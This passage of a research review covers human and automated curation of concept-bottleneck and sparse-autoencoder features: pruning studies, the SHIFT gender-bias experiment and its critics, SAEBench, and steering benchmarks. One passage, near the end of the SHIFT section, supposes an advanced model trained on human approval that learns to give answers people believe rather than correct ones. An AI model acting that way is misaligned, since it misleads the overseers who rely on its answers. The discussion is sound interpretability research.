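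On average, participants removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds per scenario. The researchers compared this with three alternatives. Random pruning removed the same number from the same ten concepts. Greedy pruning also removed the same number, but used labelled test data to choose the concept whose removal improved accuracy most at each step. Fine-tuning retrained the model on examples from the test setting. The table shows accuracy on the affected class for five of the scenarios and the average of all nine.

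| Class and misleading cue | Unedited | Random pruning | People | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, cat | 52.0% | 41.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car, snow | 62.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Couch, cat | 68.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Television, fireplace | 42.0% | 42.8% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting, lamp | 58.0% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |
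| Average of all nine | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

People's pruning beat random pruning in all nine scenarios, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Random pruning slightly reduced accuracy, so the improvement came from which concepts people removed, not from having fewer concepts.

The other two comparisons help explain why people sometimes gained little. With the couch, greedy pruning did 13 points better than people, so people had missed a better choice from the same ten concepts. With the television, greedy pruning barely helped either, although fine-tuning more than doubled the accuracy. The main limitation there was the list of concepts, so reading it more carefully would have helped little. Neither method is a strict upper limit, since people did better than greedy pruning with the car, and fine-tuning made the painting scenario worse.

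Every scenario contained a planted flaw, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. The experiment therefore shows how well people choose what to remove when a model has a flaw, but not how much they would damage a model without one.

### Comparisons a curation experiment needs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues still left out an automatic method that uses no labelled test data, such as having a language model read the same ten names. Without it, their results show that common sense about the concepts is useful, but not that it has to come from a person. A full experiment would compare the model that people edited with each of these alternatives:

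| Alternative | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | Total effect of the edit |
| Retraining without removal, if the edit involves retraining | Effect of removal beyond that of retraining |
| Random removal of the same number from the same list | Value of the person's choices |
| Automatic choice from the same list, without test labels | Whether a person adds anything to a cheaper method |
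| Choice from the same list using test labels | How far the person falls short of a well-informed choice |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | How far the edit falls short of retraining on the right data |

Data used for choosing or fine-tuning has to be separate from the data used for the final measurement. Experimenters should also try the edits on models without a known flaw, to measure how much harm unnecessary removals do.

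### When removing the right concept doesn't help

A person can correctly identify a misleading concept, remove it, and still get a worse model. In a separate experiment without participants, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the known misleading concept in ten scenarios. Average accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 68.6%, and accuracy fell in three scenarios. Removing a large weight from a class puts that class at a disadvantage against the others. When they also enlarged the class's remaining weights to restore the original total, average accuracy reached 75.0%.

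Later results were less favourable. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed the claims about the models' accuracy and about building them without labelled concept data, but did not reproduce the claim that the models allow global editing. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar test in which pruning reduced a linear bottleneck model's average accuracy from about 85% to 78%. These averages cover all five classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracy on the affected class in the study with participants.

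Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested concept removal with six users and two kinds of image model. One was the design by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with about 10 to 30 named concepts. The other, PIP-Net, had about 100 to 200, which users judged from image patches. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. The researchers measured accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst, such as waterbirds against land or landbirds against water.

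| Model and dataset | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Removal and ordinary retraining | Removal and corrected retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Named concepts, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Named concepts, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing features, with no other change, helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed the model with named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts has little else to use once it loses its main cue. Ordinary retraining could also bring the problem back through a related concept. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "harbor", the retrained model used "water" to recognise waterbirds.

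The corrected retraining uses the flagged concepts to change the training data. The program first records how strongly each flagged concept activates on every training image. It then shuffles the class labels and trains a second classifier to distinguish the real pairs of labels and activations from the shuffled ones. If that classifier gives a pair probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

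u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird against water is common in the real data, so its η might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. A waterbird against land is rare, so its η might be 0.8 and its weight 4. The program also mixes pictures of the unwanted backgrounds into some of the training images. After this retraining, the model relies less on the background.

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with a language model that judged the named concepts. After corrected retraining, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 58.3% with the language model and 51.9% with people. On MetaShift, it was 87.5% with the language model and 89.3% with people. The results for people on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points, so these figures don't show whether the language model or people did better, but they suggest that simple judgements about named concepts may not need a person. The researchers did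 not flag random concepts as a comparison, so part of the gain could come from the retraining method.

### Whether the conditions hold for large models

People helped most when the misleading cue was easy to see and name, and when they had few items to judge. *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (2025) describes an extreme case in which six users each saw a list of ten concepts for an object detector and all removed the same ones in each of three rounds. Detection precision improved by 12.8%, 17.4% and 16.8%. Because the users made identical edits, the results are evidence about only one series of edits.

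In FIND, the cues were unusually easy to see. A filter that spans two words can respond only to those two words, so a word cloud shows nearly everything that activates it. Units in a large language model can respond to the whole preceding text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had difficulty even with a small recurrent network, whose units also combine information from across a text. On restaurant reviews, disabling that network's ten best-rated units had almost no effect, while disabling the middle ten reduced macro F1 from 0.799 to 0.785. The researchers suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what the units did.

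The number of units is also a problem. With ten workers per unit, FIND needs 300 answers for a network with 30 units and 163,840 for an SAE with 16,384 features. Participants in the pruning study spent about 3.4 seconds per concept, and at that rate one person would need more than 900 hours to judge a million features. The participants also read names that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas an SAE feature's description may be wrong.

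Even a visible cue with an accurate name can be hard to judge. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found a feature for double colons after bold headings that fired on 54,293 peer reviews written by GPT-4o and only 11 written by people. They say it is unclear whether such a formatting habit is a spurious clue or a legitimate sign of machine writing. They selected features by an automatic score and did not test people's choices, so their accuracy results are not evidence on whether human curation helps.

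The closest recent experiments with recruited participants used image models, so the case for human curation in large language models still rests largely on analogy. The analogy is strongest for a narrow classifier built on a large model's activations, where a detector can reduce the candidates to a few dozen features. SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted SAE features from such a classifier, is one example. People can judge every candidate on a list that short, but a misleading feature that the detector leaves off will stay in the model.

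## The SHIFT experiment on gender bias, its automated version and its critics

In SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person chooses which of the SAE features behind a classifier's decisions to remove. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested it on a classifier that had learned to use gender to predict people's professions. They inspected the features that most affected its output and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. After they retrained its last layer, the classifier did about as well as one trained on unbiased data. However, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the human choices, and critics later removed the same bias without an SAE.

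### The biographies and the classifier

The texts come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues made two datasets from it. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting either profession or gender. The balanced set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied on gender would predict profession poorly.

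The researchers trained the classifier on the ambiguous set and measured its accuracy on the balanced set. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of a small language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. In Gemma, it worked equally well on the ambiguous set at many layers, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer where it generalised worst. This left the most room for improvement, but it also made the starting bias larger than at a typical layer.

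### Estimating each feature's effect

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to switch it off and see how the classifier's error changes. Let m be the error on one biography, calculated as minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature with activation a is then

effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged)

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the classifier. The 16 SAEs for Pythia have more than 500,000 features in total, so testing each one separately would take too long. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from the gradient instead:

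effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the error changes as the activation rises, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every feature. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the error falls by 0.2 for each extra unit of activation, switching the feature off raises the error by an estimated 0.6 (−0.2 × −3).

This estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between a and zero, which works poorly for some early parts of the model, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points in that range. They summed each feature's effects over the tokens in each biography, averaged the sums across biographies and kept the features whose mean effect exceeded a threshold in magnitude. The final list had 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

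This detector ranks features by their effect on the output, whereas most of those described so far rank them by correlation with a concept. It still cannot separate gender features from profession features, because both reduce the error on the ambiguous set, so a person has to make that distinction.

### Who judged the features

The researchers judged each feature themselves, looking at its top-activating examples from a large body of general text and at the tokens it made more or less likely. One feature fired on words related to women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. Another fired on nursing words such as "RN", so they kept it. They marked 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features as irrelevant to the task. Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names.

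Marks and colleagues don't describe any blinding or a second, independent judge, and they acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. They had also built the datasets and knew that gender was the unwanted cue, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that SHIFT can work even when nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance.

They recruited other machine learning researchers, from an online AI safety community, to rate how interpretable the Pythia units were from 0 to 100. The average rating was 81.5 for the 30 SAE features with the largest effects on the biography task, 52.8 for random SAE features and 32.6 for random neurons. These ratings suggest that the 30 features were unusually easy to interpret. The raters did not judge whether a feature was relevant to profession, so their ratings cannot be used to check the SHIFT researchers' choices.

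### Results on balanced data

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. Profession accuracy should be high, and gender accuracy should be close to 50%. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with professor counted as male and nurse as female. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate.

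| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random SAE features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept-based baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
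| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

A classifier gives one answer per biography. For a female professor or a male nurse, that answer can match the profession or the gender but not both, so the profession and gender accuracies can add up to at most 150%. The original Pythia classifier's accuracies add up to 149.3%. It got the profession right for more than 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but for only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

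SHIFT removed nearly all the dependence on gender in both models, but in Gemma it also damaged the classifier considerably. The sum of the two accuracies fell to 127.5%, which means the edited classifier was right about only 78% of the male professors and female nurses, the groups it had been trained on. Retraining the last layer on only the ambiguous set repaired this damage. Gender accuracy still stayed close to 50%, presumably because ablation had left little information about gender for the classifier to relearn.

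The concept-based baseline also relies on human knowledge but doesn't need an SAE. The researchers listed 20 keywords, ten related to nursing, such as "triage", and ten related to professors, such as "tenure", and used them as the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. In Gemma, this did much better than SHIFT without retraining and came within five percentage points of SHIFT with retraining. A person who can name the relevant concepts may therefore get most of the benefit without inspecting any features.

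The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose the neurons, the results were poor, because the neurons that carried information about gender also helped predict profession. This comparison is good evidence that SAE features were better suited to this kind of editing than neurons.

### How much the person's choices mattered

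Ablating random features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak test of the person's judgement because the researchers seem to have drawn those features from the whole SAE. Fewer than half the features in each Pythia SAE fired even once in a test batch, so many of the random ones probably did nothing on the biographies. If the researchers had instead drawn 55 features at random from the 67 on the Pythia list, at least 43 would have been ones they had marked as irrelevant, and accuracy would surely have changed. The comparison is better evidence that the detector works, since it found a few dozen influential features among hundreds of thousands, than that the person judged those features well.

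After the detector had made its list, the person's contribution was to keep 12 features in Pythia and three in Gemma from being ablated. Ablating the whole list, or random sets of 55 features from the Pythia list and 43 from the Gemma list, would show how much the person's choices affected the results, but Marks and colleagues report neither comparison. They also don't report results from retraining the last layer after a different set of ablations, so it isn't clear how much the final accuracies of 93.1% and 95.0% depend on which features the person kept.

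The comparison with balanced labels is more informative. For this comparison, a program ablated the same number of features from the same list, choosing those with the largest effect on gender accuracy. In the first version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) called their own judgements "highly informative" because SHIFT without retraining matched this program on Pythia. But any two sets of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 from a list of 46 share at least 40, so similar results were likely whoever chose the features.

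The differences between the two are therefore more interesting than the match. In Pythia, accuracy on the worst group was 13 points higher with the person's set than with the program's, although the sets differed by at most 12 features. In Gemma, it was about seven points lower with the person's set, and the sets differed by at most three features. A few choices can matter a lot, but these results don't show whether the person or the program makes them better. The program also didn't select features to maximise accuracy on the worst group.

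### A language model as the judge

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person in SHIFT with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to compare SAEs, reasoning that a better SAE should let SHIFT remove an unwanted concept more cleanly. They used professors and nurses, other pairs of professions, and product reviews in which the type of product coincided with the reviewer's opinion.

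Their detector scores a feature for a concept as

(d · P) × (a₁ − a₀)

where d is the feature's direction in the model's activations, P is the direction that the probe uses, and a₁ and a₀ are the feature's mean activations on texts with and without the concept. The first part measures how strongly the feature pushes the probe's answer. The second part removes features that push hard but fire equally on both kinds of text.

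Claude then read five top-activating examples for each high-scoring feature and the five tokens the feature promoted most, and rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. The program ablated the features Claude rated as unrelated to the concept the classifier was supposed to use.

Claude often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted even a score of 1 as a relation. A profession feature mistakenly scored 0 would be ablated. In the prompt, the researchers also told Claude to treat features with no coherent pattern as unrelated to every concept, so these would be ablated too, though a human judge might keep them.

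To compare Claude's ratings with human ones, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and calculated Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ between Claude's ratings and human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of the examples. The researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable, but they had adjusted the prompt after looking at examples where the ratings differed, so agreement on new examples might be lower. They also don't report how well two people agree with each other. Without that figure, a κ of 0.44 could mean either that Claude is a poor substitute for a person or that the question has no clear answer for many features.

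Karvonen and colleagues also tried leaving out the judge. They trained a probe to predict the unwanted concept and ablated the features with the highest scores for that probe. SHIFT scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, so the faster version without the judge is a fair way to rank SAEs. The correlation does not measure whether the judge improved the edits, because the scores could be correlated even if one set were always higher. The version without a judge also needs labels for the unwanted concept, and SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has them.

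The probes that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma relied mostly on profession, so they had to ablate profession features and measure the improvement in predicting gender. The batch size used in training also affected how much a probe relied on each concept. Either concept can serve as the unwanted one in a benchmark of SAEs, but these results complicate the claim that SHIFT corrects a bias people care about. Even in the same language model, the bias depended on how the researchers set up the classifier.

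### Targeted probe perturbation and SAEBench

Because SHIFT needs a dataset in which two concepts coincide, Karvonen and colleagues introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. TPP trains one probe for each class and finds the features that most affect each probe. It then ablates the features for one class at a time and measures the accuracy of all the probes. In a good result, accuracy drops sharply for the targeted class's probe and hardly at all for the others.

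Suppose the classes are professions and the program ablates the features it selected for nurses. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while the probes for dentists and architects lose three points each, the difference between the drops is 32 points. If the dentist probe also falls to 70%, some of the "nurse" features probably represent medicine in general. The test measures how well an SAE separates related concepts, and it doesn't require anyone to judge which concept should stay.

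The judge made a visible difference for one SAE, which was randomly initialised and had learned nothing. Without a judge, it did fairly well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues think this happened because about 9,000 of its features were active at once, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of its input activations. With so many active features, a program can find some combination that affects one probe and has little effect on the others. A judge who has to recognise a concept in each feature would reject most of them. This is an argument for inspecting features to screen out meaningless ones, even when inspection adds little to the ranking of ordinary SAEs.

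In 2025, both tests became part of a larger benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The benchmark includes the automated SHIFT test under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR), which the 2024 paper had already introduced. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with unbiased training − original accuracy)

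By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score about 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

SCR has largely lost its human component. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the SAEBench version of the test, selects features with a probe trained on the unwanted concept, with no person or language model reading them. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still explains SCR with the example of male professors and female nurses. A high score is evidence that an SAE represents gender in a small group of features that a labelled dataset can locate, but it doesn't show whether a person could have found the same group by reading examples.

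SAEBench found that, with most SAE designs, ablating a fixed number of features removed less of the unwanted concept as the SAE got wider. The pattern remained when the researchers ablated more features, so it wasn't just because they were editing a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. They suspect that wider SAEs split a concept into many narrow features. If so, a human inspector trying to remove gender bias would have to recognise and ablate many narrow gender features, and any they missed would leave some of the bias in place. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, generally improved with width in Gemma, but they had no such advantage in the smaller model Pythia-160M.

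Some newer work also uses language models for the inspection. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP, a model that links images with text, by breaking its weights down into 4,096 directions. These were too many to inspect by hand, so GPT-5-mini read a short list of concepts for each direction and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they related to backgrounds or locations. The program removed every direction that scored 3 or more. Rating features against a known flaw is easier than the task in SHIFT, where the judge has to decide what is irrelevant to the classifier's purpose, but somebody must already know the flaw.

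### Whether the task needs an SAE

Critics of the original experiment argue that Bias in Bios is too simple to show that SAEs are useful. Gender appears in a biography mainly through individual tokens such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", so a method that recognises only single tokens would be enough to remove the bias.

The results of Karvonen and colleagues support this argument. They repeated the experiment on Pythia but varied where in the model they ablated features. The embedding, the first step in a language model, converts each token into a list of numbers without using the surrounding text, so an SAE feature there can respond only to which token is present.

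| Where the features were ablated | Profession accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 only | 84% |
| Layer 4 only, with a newer type of SAE | 90% |

Features that could detect only single tokens did almost as well as the full set. The critics found the same thing with the features that Marks and colleagues had chosen. Of the 55 ablated in Pythia, ten were in the embedding. Ablating only these ten, the simplest features, raised accuracy on the worst group more than ablating only the other 45. Profession accuracy was 85.6% with the ten ablated and 84% with the 45 ablated, and accuracy on the worst group was 72.3% and 58.5%, respectively.

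The critics then removed the bias without an SAE, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies in the ambiguous set and training a new probe on what was left. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%. SHIFT with retraining still did better at that layer, possibly because names and other gendered words remained in the text. But anyone who only wants a fair classifier can use layer 1. In another model, the critics got 92.7% with a probe trained directly on the embeddings, a method that hardly uses the language model.

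These experiments weaken the case for SAEs much more than the case for human judgement. Somebody still had to know that gender should not affect the answer and write a list of gendered words. Deleting those words applies this knowledge to the text instead of to the model's activations, as the crowd workers did when they removed misleading words from the newsgroup classifier. The keywords in the concept-based baseline are a third way to apply it. All three methods worked reasonably well, which suggests that people contributed mainly by knowing which concept mattered for the task. None of the methods shows that a person who reads features one by one makes better choices than a program given the same knowledge.

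The critics argue that this task is too easy to distinguish a good method from a poor one, though they don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They call for tests on concepts that a list of words could not capture.

### Cues that no available data can separate

Samuel Marks, one of SHIFT's creators, accepts that the task was easier than he had expected and says this makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. He also doubts that interpretability is especially useful for discovering an unwanted cue. In his view, the interesting result is that people who know about the cue can remove it without labelled data that separates it from the intended cue.

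The simplest solution is usually to collect biographies of male nurses and female professors, and a few hundred would make SHIFT unnecessary. But Marks and colleagues argue that the structure of some problems rules this out. One example is a dataset in which all the texts of one class come from one source, so the source predicts the class perfectly. Another is an advanced language model trained on human approval. If people can't check the model's answers to difficult questions, training may equally reward giving the correct answer and giving the answer that the person believes is correct. Someone who could recognise the features behind each behaviour might be able to ablate those behind the second.

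One objection is that such cases may be rare. Interpretability research takes a lot of work, and the same effort might produce data that separates the two cues. To separate approval from correctness, for example, researchers could write questions that most people get confidently wrong but experts can answer. Marks's argument applies only where this fails, for instance because the model behaves differently on questions that people can check.

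In those cases, the person's judgement would also be harder to make and verify. A pronoun feature is easy to recognise from its top-activating examples. A feature for "this is true" and one for "the reader believes this" would fire on nearly the same texts, so their examples would look alike. Researchers would also have no balanced set for checking afterwards whether the person had chosen well. They would have to test their judges on artificial problems where separating labels exist but are hidden from the judges. Bias in Bios had such labels, but its judges already knew which cue to look for, and that cue was easy to spot.

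To label the two features correctly, an inspector would need some texts in which the truth and the reader's belief differ. Anyone who can write thousands of these can train the classifier on them and skip the inspection. SHIFT would be most useful when people can write enough of them to check what a feature responds to, but too few to train on.

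## Steering benchmarks that compare ways of selecting features

SHIFT removes a concept from a classifier, but researchers more often use SAE features to steer a language model towards a concept. They usually pick a feature by its label, which describes the texts that activate it. Steering depends on what the feature makes the model write, which even an accurate label may predict poorly.

### The AxBench task

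*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other ways of steering. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of SAE features whose labels a language model had written. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

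score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same benchmark, steered Gemma with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. This response received ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response received 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0.

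Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, used five instructions to choose the best strength, and measured the score on five others.

The table shows average scores across the four layers. Detection is a separate test, scored by AUROC, of how well each method recognises texts that contain the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. DiffMean steers with the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

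| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin. DiffMean, which only subtracts one average from another, also beat the SAE features, but some other simple methods did worse than SAE features, including steering along the direction of a linear probe. The SAE method was at a disadvantage because it had only the label for each concept, while most of the other methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept. Wu and colleagues also partly attribute the SAE features' poor result to the labels themselves, because automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss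 abstract concepts.

### Good detectors that steer badly

To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

The linear probe shows the same gap, and a simple example explains it. Suppose one number in the model's activations equals the concept plus some noise, and a second number equals the noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

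An SAE avoids this problem because it has separate directions for reading a feature (in the encoder) and writing it (in the decoder), so its best detectors must steer badly for another reason.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest that some features mainly respond to patterns in the input text, while others mainly influence the model's output. They score each feature on both roles, using the 20 tokens it promotes most. They find these tokens from the feature's decoder direction, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons.

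To compute the input score, the program takes the token with the highest activation from each of up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear among the 20 promoted tokens.

For the output score, the program gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly amplifies the feature. It finds the highest-ranked of the 20 promoted tokens and calculates

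P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gains. This takes one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

A high input score means a feature fires on the same tokens it promotes. A high output score means amplifying the feature makes the model likely to write one of those tokens. A feature that fires on "primary" would score high on both only if it made the model likely to write "primary" next. But the word after "primary" is more often "school", so a feature that helps predict the next word is unlikely to promote the current one.

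Arad and colleagues describe a feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that had an input score of 0.822 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". In layer 22, a feature that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. When they steered with it, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

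Across 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Both were low in between. A few features scored high on both, but even these often made the model produce a related word instead of the expected one. For example, one feature whose most promoted token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

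A person who looked at the promoted tokens of the "hair" feature would still have labelled it correctly, because the tokens are all forms of that word. The activating examples alone would have given them much less evidence for the label.

### How much the output score helped

In a first test, Arad and colleagues counted how often steered texts contained a feature's 20 promoted tokens. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

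AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept named in the label. The table shows the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised Arad and colleagues' score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered results with Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features already scored much higher than that, which they suggest may be because they drew different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable.

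The filter also removes concepts from the SAE average, because the benchmark pairs each concept with only one feature. The scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 still cover all 500 concepts, including those whose SAE features failed the filter. The result therefore shows that the output score can predict which features will steer well, but not that the score can be used to find a better feature for a given concept.

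### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the filter. Their labels are the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A program matches each tag to the features that fire most selectively on posts with that tag, using an adjusted F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

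Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is fixed at 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten false negatives. This weighting favours features that fire heavily only when the tag is the main topic of a post. The program drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeps the best 50 pairs.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned these settings by hand. They looked at the labels the program had assigned in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, adjusted the settings to raise the concept rating, and repeated this a few times. They tuned on seven forums and kept four others, along with all of layer 17, for testing.

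With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. The LoRA scores are those Wu and colleagues published for their own concepts, in nearby layers. Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball" may be easier concepts, since prompting also did better with them than with the original labels. On the concept rating alone, SAE features nearly matched prompting. This suggests that most of the labels were right and that the remaining gap came mainly from damage to fluency and instruction following, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as a form of "controlled damage".

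The ratings are also imperfect. When steering with a "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the language-model judge gave the concept a 0, although hypertrophy is the muscle growth that training produces. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear bias for or against any method.

Removing the output score from the procedure lowered the results only modestly, so most of the gain came from the link between features and tags. Some of the gain came from the choice of features rather than their new labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the selected features' original automatic labels, those features still steered better than random features with their own labels.

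This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. One difference is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 strongest matches. Skipping the hard concepts raises the average. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested with a different family of SAEs.

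### Steering with many features at once

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) avoid the problem of skipped concepts by comparing feature selections on the same tasks. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B to change the sentiment of a text, reduce toxicity, or resolve conflicts between the model's stored knowledge and the prompt. Each edit used a set of features ranked by one of four statistical scores.

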